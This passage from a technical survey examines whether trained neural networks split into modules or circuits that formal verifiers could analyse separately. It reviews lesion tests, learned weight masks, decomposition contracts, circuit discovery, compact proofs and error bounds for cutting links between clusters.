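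The effect measure is biased in the other direction. Suppose that half the pieces do no damage and the other half do twice the damage of an average random group. The pieces are then as important on average as random groups, but their effects are 0 and 1.33, which average 0.67. An average effect below 1 therefore doesn't establish that clusters matter less than random groups.

Few of the pieces were responsible for particular classes. In VGG-16, removing a piece usually damaged the classes more evenly than removing a random group did. The CIFAR-10 network had an odd combination of a high Fisher statistic and a very low effect, which suggests that a few pieces were strongly tied to certain classes while most were hardly tied to any.

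The pieces were more coherent when Hod and colleagues measured coherence by visual features. They generated images to excite all the neurons in a group at once, and found that a single image could usually excite a piece more strongly than a random group. They also trained networks to add two digits shown side by side, as Filan and colleagues had. Almost all the clusters in the first layer responded mainly to one half of the image. Later layers still have to combine the two digits, so a division in the first layer doesn't mean that the rest of the network is divided.

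*Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2022 workshop paper by Casper, Hod and colleagues, describes image classifiers up to ImageNet scale as "often highly clusterable and locally specialized". The lesion results support the weaker claim that these networks contain some important clusters.

Redundancy might partly explain even this result. If a network has several near-copies of a neuron, a clustering method will tend to group them. Removing that cluster removes all the copies, whereas removing a random group of the same size leaves some in place. The cluster would then look important even though it contained only near-copies of one neuron.

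Hod and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this explains everything. Clusters based on correlated activity should pick up copies more easily, but they weren't reliably more important than clusters based on weights. They also trained VGG networks without dropout or L2 regularization, which should contain fewer copies. In these networks, the effect on accuracy rose from 0.68 to 1.03, although the Fisher statistic fell from 1.50 to 1.27. The evidence on their coherence is less certain, because the figures in the visualization table exactly match the lesion figures, which looks like a copying error.

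Redundancy can also hide a function. If two clusters can each do the same job, removing either one may do no damage at all.

A lesion test measures how much the output depends on a cluster. Its main weakness for a verifier is that it doesn't measure how much the cluster depends on the rest of the network. A cluster that exchanges signals with the whole network could be extremely important and still be impossible to analyse on its own.

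### Learning a mask for one function

Csordás and colleagues start from a function and look for the weights that perform it, so they don't need to find clusters first. Their method works on any trained network.

1. Train the network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
2. Choose a target function, such as addition in a network that can both add and multiply.
3. Give every weight a probability of being kept, initially 0.9. Adjust the probabilities so that the remaining network performs the target function, with a penalty for keeping weights it doesn't need.
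4. Keep the weights with a final probability above one half and set the others to zero.

The final mask can only keep or remove a weight. If it could also rescale weights, it might create a new function instead of finding one that was already in the network.

Csordás and colleagues then inverted the mask, which removed exactly the weights that the target function used. If the two functions are separate, this should destroy the target function and leave the other intact. They tested this on two tasks, with both a feedforward network and an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes its input over several steps. In the first task, the network added or multiplied two numbers modulo 100, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. In the second, it added two pairs of numbers, with different inputs and outputs for each pair.

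| Task | Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on that function | Accuracy on the other function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply | Feedforward | Addition | 13% | 69% |
| Add or multiply | Feedforward | Multiplication | 17% | 20% |
| Add or multiply | LSTM | Addition | 2% | 6% |
| Add or multiply | LSTM | Multiplication | 2% | 1% |
| Two additions | Feedforward | First pair | 20% | 94% |
| Two additions | Feedforward | Second pair | 21% | 92% |
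| Two additions | LSTM | First pair | 2% | 100% |
| Two additions | LSTM | Second pair | 2% | 99% |

In the two-addition task, the network learned addition twice, in almost entirely separate weights. Addition and multiplication were much harder to separate. They shared fewer weights in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers, so there was some specialization, but removing one operation badly damaged the other in most cases.

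Csordás and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks tend to use different weights for different functions but fail to reuse weights when the same function is needed again. They also conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the functions are. Their explanation is that to reuse an adder, the network must send each pair of numbers to it and send the answers to the right place. Ordinary weights have to transform the data and route it at the same time, and training rarely finds weights that route the data without changing its form.

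This is a mixed result for verification. Separate weights would help, and reuse would also have helped, because one proof about the adder could have covered both pairs. But the weights separated cleanly only when the functions had different inputs and outputs. The classes in an image classifier all depend on the same pixels, which is closer to the case where separation was poor.

Reuse was also lacking in harder tasks. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise digits as their pixels were scrambled in one way after another. The network shared less than 20% of its weights across the scramblings until it began to run out of free ones, although it could have kept the later layers unchanged and learned only a new first layer to undo each scrambling.

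Csordás and colleagues trained an LSTM and a transformer to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. They trained each network on all kinds of command, then learned a mask using only some of them. The weights that the mask kept performed much worse on the combinations left out, even though the same rules governed them. In the LSTM, the mask for one set of commands removed almost half the output weights for "jump". The networks had apparently learned special weights for particular combinations. Transformers trained on school mathematics also did worse on hard questions when the mask was learned from easy ones.

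The method also found weights specific to single classes in CIFAR-10 classifiers. In a simple CNN, removing the weights that only one class needed lowered accuracy on that class by 40 to 60 percentage points, with little effect on the others. When the aeroplane weights were removed, the network often classified aeroplanes as birds or ships, probably because images of all three tend to have blue backgrounds. These results are compatible with the lesion tests, where clusters were rarely specific to a class, if classes share neurons but use some different weights. Clustering neurons can miss this kind of specialization.

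A learned mask can also be misleading, since other researchers have found masks that make networks with random weights perform tasks reasonably well. Csordás and colleagues checked for this by masking only the early or only the late layers. Accuracy usually fell only a little, so the masked layers still worked with the unmasked ones and probably performed the original operation. It fell more when they masked the early layers of a very large feedforward network. They also copied one pair's input and output weights to the other pair, so that the hidden layers couldn't distinguish the two additions. The masks then correctly showed almost complete sharing in the hidden layers.

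In a further experiment, Csordás and colleagues again removed the hidden weights used for one addition, but this time left the input and output layers unmasked. The network still performed both additions with about 90% accuracy. It seems to have contained several subnetworks that could perform the same function, and the mask had selected only one of them. A proof about that subnetwork would not cover the full network's behavior when the others also contribute.

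### Splitting the whole network

Verifying a network's parts instead of the whole requires knowing that the parts together behave like the original. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing this with a contract that a split network must satisfy.

The contract applies to classifiers. Lee and colleagues make one component for each class. Each component takes the same input as the original network and calculates a score for its class. The components start as full copies of the network. Lee and colleagues then freeze the weights and learn a mask for each component that removes half of its neurons or channels. The recombined model predicts the class with the highest score.

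Most of the possible errors lie near the decision boundary, where a small change to the input changes the predicted class. Lee and colleagues therefore train the masks partly on inputs close to the boundary. To find them, they perturb an input until its predicted class changes, then repeatedly halve the distance between two inputs with different predictions. For the final test, they use the 20% of inputs with the smallest gap between the two highest scores.

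If Sₖ is the set of neurons in component k and S is the set in the original network, the contract has three conditions:

disagreement = share of near-boundary inputs where the recombined and original models predict different classes ≤ 0.1

overlap = |Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ| / |Sᵢ ∪ Sⱼ| ≤ 0.5, for every pair of components

reduction = 1 − |Sₖ| / |S| ≥ 0.3, for every component

The main tests used BERT-small, a small language model. One version sorted encyclopedia entries from DBPedia into 14 categories, and another sorted news articles from AG News into four. For comparison, Lee and colleagues applied existing pruning methods to the DBPedia model. One, Wanda, ranks weights by their size and the activity passing through them. Another ranks neurons by how much information they carry about an entry's category.

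| Task | Method | Disagreement | Largest overlap | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia-14 | Learned masks | 0.0521 | 0.3629 | Yes |
| DBPedia-14 | Learned masks, initialized by weight size | 0.1272 | 0.9223 | No |
| DBPedia-14 | Wanda, individual weights | 0.0097 | 0.9940 | No |
| DBPedia-14 | Wanda, whole neurons | 0.3795 | 0.9885 | No |
| DBPedia-14 | Information about the class | 0.3491 | 0.8668 | No |
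| AG News | Learned masks | 0.2125 | 0.3950 | No |

Wanda preserved behaviour best when it removed individual weights, changing the prediction for fewer than 1% of near-boundary inputs. But it kept nearly the same weights for every class, producing 14 nearly identical pruned networks. This compressed the network without dividing it into parts, so the contract needs a limit on overlap. It also needs the limit on disagreement, because otherwise a method could pass by deleting different neurons at random for each class.

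The learned masks passed on DBPedia, though results varied widely by class. On its own, the component for the worst class disagreed with the original network on 51% of the near-boundary inputs, compared with 1.7% for the best. Choosing the highest score among all 14 components made up for many of these errors. On AG News, disagreement was between 18% and 31% for every class. Lee and colleagues suggest that each of the four classes may be too broad for half a network to handle, but they acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several other ways.

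They also tested two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, the convolutional network ResNet-34 and the vision transformer DeiT-small. Neither passed with any setting tested. Removing whole channels or neurons made the components distinct but changed too many predictions. Removing individual weights could preserve the predictions, but only if the components were almost identical.

Lee and colleagues infer that whether a network can be split depends on its architecture, and that language transformers split more easily than image models. This goes well beyond the evidence, because BERT-small passed on one task and failed on the other. They also describe decompositionality as a property of the network, not of the method used to split it. But on DBPedia, the same mask-learning method passed with one initialization and failed with another. A failure therefore means the search found no suitable split,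 and a better search might find one in ResNet-34.

The overlap condition is also weaker than it looks. Two randomly chosen halves of a network share a quarter of its neurons and together contain three quarters, so their overlap is about 0.33. The largest overlap in the successful split was 0.36, which means the two most similar components shared about 53% of their neurons, only slightly more than random halves would. With 14 components that each keep half the network, the average neuron belongs to seven of them.

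Such components are distinct but far from independent. Many verification queries check whether one class scores higher than another on every input in a set. For the two most similar components, that query would involve about 73% of the original neurons. A verifier could bound each score separately, but this might lose the relationship between the scores and fail to prove a true property.

The contract is also limited because it is a statistical estimate. Lee and colleagues add 0.0115 to the DBPedia disagreement to allow for sampling error, giving 0.0636 with 95% confidence. Having two close scores is related to being near the boundary but isn't the same, and this allowance doesn't cover the difference. It also doesn't cover inputs that an adversary chooses and that the data would almost never contain.

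Even if the estimate were exact, the recombined model would give a different answer from the original network on about one in 19 near-boundary inputs. A verifier could therefore prove a property of every component and the original network could still violate it. Transferring the proof would mean bounding the difference between the two models over every input in the query, which the contract doesn't require.

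In their introduction, Lee and colleagues write that decomposition "significantly improves the scalability" of analysis in settings related to verification. However, the paper reports no verification times, and none of its experiments run a verifier on the components or the original networks. In the discussion, they leave the use of components in verification to future work, and in the conclusion they call the connection "a key next step". They expect the computation required to depend on the size of a component instead of the full model, provided that the components can be verified independently and that the contract guarantees the original behaviour near the boundary when they are recombined.

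## Localized circuits and what can be proved from them

Each component that Lee and colleagues tested still contained half of the network. A circuit is supposed to be much smaller, containing only the few parts of the network that produce one narrow behaviour, such as choosing the right name to end a sentence. Researchers have found circuits in language models, and training a model so that most of its weights are zero makes its circuits about 16 times smaller. But researchers usually test a circuit by measuring its average behaviour on sample inputs, whereas a verifier needs a guarantee for every allowed input. Proofs that use knowledge of a network's internal algorithm exist only for very small networks, and the shortest of these proofs give much weaker bounds.

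### Finding a circuit by patching

An early and unusually detailed example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Mary is the right answer, because her name occurs only once. The paper scored the model by the logit difference, its raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

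They found the circuit with a method called path patching, which works backwards from the output.

1. Run the model on a sentence, and on a copy with three unrelated names in place of the originals.
2. Run the original sentence again, but replace what one attention head sends directly to the output with what it sent for the copy.
3. Measure the fall in the logit difference. A large fall means that the head was carrying information the model needed.
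4. Repeat the procedure for the heads that feed into the ones already found.

Three heads near the output copy a name from earlier in the sentence. Four others steer them away from the repeated name, and several more detect the repetition. The complete circuit has 26 heads. To test it, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with random names. The circuit alone had a logit difference 0.46 below the full model's, a faithfulness of 87%.

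Wang and colleagues report that this circuit is 1.1% of the model, but they count each head separately at every position in the sentence. Counted once each, the circuit's 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144. The test also left all the MLP blocks in place, and the model could not do the task without the ones after the first layer. A verifier that worked on this circuit would therefore still have to deal with every neuron in GPT-2 small.

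### Smaller circuits from sparse weights

The strongest recent evidence for small circuits comes from models with very few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

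They then chose 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they learned a mask that removes as many nodes as possible while keeping the error on the task below a target. A node is a single neuron or a single channel through which a component reads or writes. The mask replaces each removed node with its average value. The resulting circuits had about 16 times fewer edges than circuits from dense models with a similar loss on the training data. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so these circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

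The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quote and another distinguishes single quotes from double ones. A later attention head finds the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the string. The four main components of this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only 9 of them. The other 32 may have little effect on the test examples, but a verifier would have to bound their effect on every allowed input.

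At a fixed model size, making the weights sparser simplifies the circuits but worsens the predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, though Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. To partly address this, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with maps that translate between the two sets of activations. The results are preliminary, and a proof about the sparse model would cover the dense one only if somebody also proved that the two agree.

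Small circuits can also share weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have an understandable role on their own, far more than in dense models. It also notes that one weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each, so finding many small circuits does not by itself divide the network into independent parts.

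### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition, which Braun and others introduced in 2025, is a method for finding mechanisms in networks trained in the ordinary way. It writes the list of all a network's weights as a sum of components, each of which should correspond to one mechanism. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which presents one of the newest versions, explicitly links the method to modularity. Networks don't appear to use all their parameters on every input, and if they had no distinct parts for different inputs, nobody could decompose them into functional units.

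The first version needed a lot of memory because each component had as many numbers as the network had weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced these components with smaller subcomponents. As *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains, each subcomponent has rank one, meaning it is the product of one column of numbers and one row. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a subcomponent can be stored as 2,000 numbers instead of a million.

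According to *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026), a decomposition has to meet four requirements:

1. The subcomponents add up to the original weights.
2. On any input, one can remove any combination of the inactive subcomponents without changing the output.
3. Each subcomponent is as simple as possible.
4. Each input activates as few of them as possible.

A second network, trained at the same time, learns which subcomponents are active on which inputs.

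If the second requirement held throughout an input set, a verifier could drop every subcomponent that is inactive on the whole set. But training can only encourage this property on sampled inputs. The inputs in a large set might also collectively activate most of the subcomponents, even if each input activates only a few. Researchers have scaled the method to a transformer with four blocks and 28 million non-embedding parameters. *Targeted Recovery* reduces the computation by looking only for the mechanisms that process a chosen subset of the data, which is closer to what a verification query with a limited input set would need.

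### Reasons to doubt a circuit

Dense networks may be hard to decompose partly because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share them. Suppose two neurons represent three features as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU recovers the right answer by turning the negative values into zero. If the first two features are both present with strength 1, each reads as ½ instead of 1. The average error is tiny when features rarely occur together, but an adversary can choose an input that combines them.

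Sparse training partly addresses the problem of neurons that mix features, because a neuron with only a few connections has fewer ways to mix them. But Gao and colleagues found that only some of the nodes in their string circuit kept exactly the same meaning across all the training data.

Backup behaviour is a more direct problem for methods that remove parts. When Wang and colleagues removed all three heads that copy the name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that don't normally do this job had taken over. They suspect that dropout during training taught the model to compensate for missing parts. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, but it still wasn't fully complete. If a circuit contains everything the model uses, removing the same heads from both should leave them performing similarly. A search for bad cases found sets of heads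 whose removal produced a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the intact model's logit difference.

Faithfulness scores also depend on what replaces the removed parts, and there are several defensible choices. Wang and colleagues found that setting activations to zero gave noisy results, since later parts of the network may rely on an activation's average value. An average over the original sentences would have preserved the fact that one name is repeated, which is part of what the circuit has to detect, so they averaged over sentences with three random names instead.

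Even a sensible intervention can be weak evidence for an explanation of a network. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated interventions that earlier researchers had used to support an explanation of certain small networks, but on a network for which that explanation could not be true. The results still seemed to support it. The paper also cites work by Miller and others as evidence that many common interpretations are imprecise or incomplete.

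Several different circuits can also pass the same test. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a toy network that combines six Boolean components by exclusive or, so that two equal components cancel. The first component is x₂, the second is x₁ and the fourth is the exclusive or of x₁ and x₂. The whole network computes x₂. The first component alone also computes x₂, as do the second and fourth together, though the two circuits share no components. In GPT-2 small, a simpler circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful as the full circuit.

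This would worry a researcher who wants to know how the network really works, but a verifier can use any circuit that provably gives nearly the same output as the network on every allowed input.

### From an average to a guarantee

The 87% faithfulness score compares two averages, so a circuit whose logit difference was 2 too high on half of the sentences and 2 too low on the other half would score perfectly. Comparing the outputs sentence by sentence would be a finer measure, but it would still cover only the sampled sentences. The disagreement rate in Lee and colleagues' contract has the same limitation.

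A guarantee for a circuit C of a network f would have this form:

for every x in the input set, |f_C(x) − f(x)| ≤ δ, for each output

If a verifier then proves that the circuit scores class A above class B by more than 2δ on every input in the set, the network must also score A above B on those inputs, because each of its two scores differs from the circuit's by at most δ. The hard part is proving the δ bound, since it involves everything outside the circuit.

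Circuits can already help with a verifier's other task, finding inputs that violate a property. Wang and colleagues knew that their circuit detects a repeated name, so they added a sentence that repeated the other name too. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from less than 1%. Gao and colleagues found that one of their sparse models detects nested lists by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the signal, and the complete model did fail on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. Someone might have found these examples by trial and error, as Wang and colleagues admit about theirs, but a circuit makes the search much shorter.

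### Proofs built from an explanation

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) make the most direct attempt to turn knowledge of a circuit into a proof. They trained 151 tiny transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one attention head, no MLP block and about 8,300 parameters. On average, the models answered 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences correctly.

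A proof in this setting has two parts. The first is a program that reads a model's weights and returns a number. The second is a general argument that this number is a lower bound on the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Gross and colleagues measure the length of the proof by how many arithmetic operations the program performs, because the general argument is short by comparison.

The simplest program runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model, but the computation grows exponentially with sequence length.

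To shorten the proof, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the models find the largest number. The score that determines attention rises steadily with the size of a number, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one. The attention head then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path, which lets the last number affect the output without going through the head.

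Their second program checks only sequences that contain at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Attention takes a weighted average, so any sequence with more distinct numbers behaves like a mixture of these simpler ones. If the model is right on all the relevant simple sequences, it is right on the mixture too. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of combinations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and still proves an accuracy of 95%.

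Shorter proofs can't check every combination of three numbers. They group together all numbers well below the largest and assume that these do as much harm as the worst of them could. They also find the worst case for different parts of the model separately, which can make the bound much looser than necessary. Suppose that one part contributes y to a score and another contributes −y + z, where y is 0 or 10 and z is −0.1 or 0.1. The sum is never below −0.1. But the separate minimums are 0 and −10.1, which add up to −10.1, because the first occurs when y is 0 and the second when y is 10. Gross and colleagues avoid this with what they call the mean+diff trick. They move the second part's average over z, which is −y, into the first part. The first part is then always 0 and the second is at least −0.1, so the bound is exact.

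The table shows average results for some of the 102 proof strategies. The rank-one proofs replace the matrix of attention scores with a single simple pattern, and the program bounds the resulting error separately.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without mean+diff | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Rank-one attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% |
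| Rank-one attention scores, simpler error bound | 2²² | 28.4% |

Gross and colleagues conclude that shorter proofs require more understanding of the model, and that better understanding gives tighter bounds. The two sub-cubic proofs support this, since one proves twice the accuracy of the other with the same amount of computation. They also found that bounds were usually tighter for models whose attention scores were closer to a single pattern, even when the proofs were the same length.

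But by far the largest reduction in proof length comes from replacing brute force with the cubic proof, which depends mostly on a property of every one-layer, attention-only transformer and needs little knowledge of what these models learned. Using the rest of the explanation shortened the proof only by a further factor of about 16 and lowered the proved accuracy by 25 percentage points. These proofs also bound the share of all sequences that the model answers correctly, whereas a verification query covers every input in a set, so a bound of 95% would leave one in twenty inputs undecided.

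### Unstructured noise

The weak bounds come largely from the parts of the weights that the explanation leaves out. In these models, the main pattern in the attention scores is about 620 times stronger than the next one, so a rank-one approximation of the whole matrix is very accurate. That matrix is a product of several smaller ones, and Gross and colleagues tried approximating each of those separately, which would have avoided multiplying them. Each error was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the proof worthless.

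When a hundred errors of size 0.01 are added, the total is usually around 0.1 if their signs are random, but 1 if they all have the same sign. A proof has to use the bound of 1 unless it includes a reason why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks no short reason exists, and the only way to find out whether the errors cancel may be to do the full calculation. Their models have only one layer, and in a deep network such errors could accumulate over many layers.

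They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates of typical behavior. The estimates might well give useful figures for larger models, but unlike the bounds, they would not rule out an input on which the errors add up instead of cancelling, and an adversary would look for such an input.

### Neurons and symmetry

Neurons that switch on or off are the main source of difficulty for verifiers, and the models of Gross and colleagues have none. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to a transformer with 512 ReLU neurons that adds two numbers modulo 59. They found that each neuron responds mainly to one of four frequencies. The outputs of neurons that share a frequency add up like thin rectangles under a curve, and their sum approximates an integral that is largest for the correct answer.

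This explanation gives an error bound that can be computed without running the network on every input, in time that grows only linearly with the number of neurons. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so the width and position of each rectangle limit its error, whatever the two input numbers are. But the bound is loose. For the four frequencies, it limits the error to between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, while the actual error is 3% to 5%. Errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues have no fast way to calculate by how much. Their result bounds the error of the MLP's approximation, not the accuracy of the whole model.

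Wu and colleagues obtained much tighter bounds on a related problem. Their networks have one hidden layer and are trained to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. They first build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. This network is so symmetrical that running it on one input determines its accuracy on all of them. They then calculate how far the real network's scores can be from the idealized ones. Whenever the idealized network's margin is larger than this distance, the real network must also give the right answer.

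This proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time that brute force took (0.75 seconds against 2.2). It proved nothing for roughly half of the networks. Inspection showed that many of these did not follow the explanation, so the failed proofs had exposed a gap in understanding. An earlier explanation of the same kind of network, which had passed the usual intervention tests, gave no useful bound for any of them. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations by their accuracy and simplicity. Wu and colleagues caution that a poor bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the proof may be looser than necessary.

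Both studies offer some support for the idea that functional modules can shorten a proof. The neurons divide into groups, by frequency in one case and by type of symmetry in the other, and the output is approximately the sum of the groups' contributions. But clustering the weights would probably miss these groups, because neurons in every group depend on the same inputs and affect the same outputs. The researchers found the groups using the mathematics of the task, and few tasks of practical interest have such a complete mathematical description.

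### Circuits with certificates

Hadad and colleagues do the opposite and use a verifier to find the circuit. Their algorithm starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time. It keeps each removal only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit's output stays within δ of the network's output for every input in a small neighbourhood of the chosen examples.

Hadad and colleagues combine the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. The parts missing from the circuit are held at fixed values, which are zero in this experiment. The verifier then bounds the difference between the two sets of outputs. For comparison, they also ran the same algorithm with a test on sampled inputs instead of the proof. All the networks were small image networks. The table gives averages over about 100 circuits for each dataset, with circuit size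 in neurons for MNIST and in convolutional filters for the others. GTSRB contains traffic signs, and TaxiNet contains images for guiding aircraft on the ground.

| Dataset | Sampled circuits that stay faithful | Size, sampled | Size, certified | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 991 s |
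| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 180 s |

All of the certified circuits stay faithful throughout the neighbourhood, by construction. Most of the sampled circuits fail somewhere in it, even though it contains only slightly altered versions of the examples they passed. This is the clearest measurement of the gap between a sampled test and a guarantee. The certified circuits needed only a few more neurons or filters, but finding them took minutes instead of a fraction of a second.

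A second experiment addressed the choice of replacement values by letting the parts outside the circuit take any combination of values that they might have on some input in the neighbourhood. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages remained faithful under this test, depending on the dataset and method. The certified circuits again all passed, and were about the same size.

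A third result concerns circuits that are larger than necessary. In the toy network, the second and third components are both copies of x₁. The first three components give the right answer, and removing any one of them breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of x₁ does not. An algorithm that removes one component at a time would therefore stop too early. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the circuit has to pass both tests at once, the replacement values cover at least the same inputs, and a technical condition on the activations holds. Under these conditions, adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful.

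The final circuit may still not be the smallest one. To estimate the smallest size, they look for small sets of components where every faithful circuit must include at least one component from each set. They then compute the smallest selection that includes a member of every set. This problem is NP-complete, but solvers related to SAT solvers can often solve it in practice.

The main problem with using circuits to speed up verification is that this method needs a verifier that can already handle the full network. Each query is larger than an ordinary one because it contains both the network and the circuit, and the algorithm makes one query per component. The method could still save time if engineers wanted to prove many properties over the same inputs, since they could check later properties on the small circuit with a margin for δ. Hadad and colleagues measure how long it takes to find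 circuits but do not test this use. They expect their method to reach larger models as verifiers improve. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that both their approach and that of Gross and colleagues still work only on small models.

Some other certificates for circuits cover less than their names suggest. *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a discovery method will return the same circuit after a limited number of changes to its dataset. This makes the finding more reliable but doesn't bound the network's output on new inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves statements about attention that hold over a continuous set of inputs, such as which positions receive the most attention. These statements could support a larger proof, but a stable attention pattern doesn't by itself determine the output.

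*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes attempts to use a solver to verify properties of circuits, including whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a short symbolic program over a stated range of inputs. The attempts that started by finding a circuit in a trained model failed, so the researchers built circuits designed for verification. They say they are not trying to verify arbitrary language models end to end.

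## How a verifier could use modular structure

A verifier could use modular structure by analysing clusters separately or by ignoring the weak links between them. Both approaches would save a lot of work if no weights connected the clusters, but the savings shrink quickly as links appear, and trained networks have far too many. Methods with measured gains mostly rely on other kinds of structure, such as the chain of layers, neurons whose on/off states constrain one another, and neurons that behave alike.

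### Analysing clusters separately

Separating 40 unstable neurons into two independent groups, as in the earlier example, cuts the number of cases from about a trillion to about two million. In general, n unstable neurons in c equal independent groups give c × 2^(n/c) cases, so the number of cases depends mainly on the size of each group. The MNIST networks that Filan and colleagues divided into 12 clusters have 1,024 hidden neurons, or about 85 per cluster. If every neuron were unstable, a verifier would have to check 12 × 2⁸⁵, or about 5 × 10²⁶, cases even if no weights connected the clusters.

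Whether a verifier can check clusters separately also depends on the property. If the property requires one cluster's output to stay below a and another's to stay below b, the verifier can check each requirement on its own, even if both clusters receive the same inputs. This works because the property holds exactly when both requirements do. But a query about a classifier usually compares two scores, each of which sums contributions from many clusters, so it doesn't split into one requirement per cluster.

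In that case, clusters that read the same input are still coupled through it. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, and two neurons with no weight between them:

A = ReLU(x), B = ReLU(−x), output = A + B

Neurons A and B can each reach 1, so bounding them separately shows that their sum, the output, is at most 2. The true maximum is 1, because A is positive only when B is zero. The bound of 2 is sound, since the maximum of a sum never exceeds the sum of the maximums, but it is too loose to prove that the output stays below 1.5.

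The verifier can make the bound in this example exact by splitting the input range at zero, because on each half one neuron is always off and the other is at most 1. However, halving the range of every shared input gives 2^d boxes for d inputs. That is 32 boxes for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, but 2^784 for an MNIST image. Duong and colleagues also note that partitioning a five-dimensional input space is manageable but doesn't scale to the larger networks they tested.

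The shape of the input set may also couple clusters that have separate inputs. If every pixel may change by up to ε, each cluster's pixels can vary independently of the others. If ε instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, a large change to one cluster's pixels means the rest can change less. For example, if the length of (x₁, x₂) is at most 1, then x₁ + x₂ is at most about 1.41, but bounding x₁ and x₂ separately gives an upper bound of 2.

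### Cutting weak links

When a little weight crosses between clusters, a verifier could delete it, analyse the clusters separately and allow for the error. To bound the error, compare the original network with the cut one, layer by layer, using four quantities:

- e(l) is the largest difference between the two networks in the value of any neuron in layer l.
- L is the largest total absolute weight that any neuron receives from inside its own cluster.
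- δ is the largest total absolute weight that any neuron receives from outside its cluster.
- B is a bound on the size of every activation in the original network, for all allowed inputs.

Cutting the links changes a neuron's weighted sum in two ways. The values from its own cluster may each be wrong by e(l), which changes the sum by at most L·e(l). The values from other clusters are missing, which changes it by at most δB. The ReLU never makes a difference between two numbers larger, so

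e(l+1) ≤ L·e(l) + δB

Both networks receive the same input, so e(0) = 0. After n layers, the bound is

e(n) ≤ δB(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

Suppose a verifier removes the weights between clusters and analyzes the cut network. If each layer has weight L = 2 within clusters and δ = 0.05 between them, and no activation in the original network is larger than B = 1, the bound on the difference between the two networks' activations grows from 0.05 after one layer to 0.15, 0.35 and then 0.75 after four. Only about 2% of the weight (0.05 out of 2.05) crosses between clusters. Yet if the fourth layer gives the class scores, each score could be off by 0.75, so the cut network must score one class above another by more than 1.5 before the verifier can conclude that the original does too.

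In the pruned MNIST networks with dropout, about 67% of the weight was on connections between clusters. If every neuron had that share and the same total incoming weight of 2.05, δ would be about 1.37 and L about 0.68. The error bound would then be 3.4, which is too large to be useful when activations are no larger than 1. The bound for a real network may be even larger, because the measured shares are averages over the whole network, but L and δ have to hold for every neuron.

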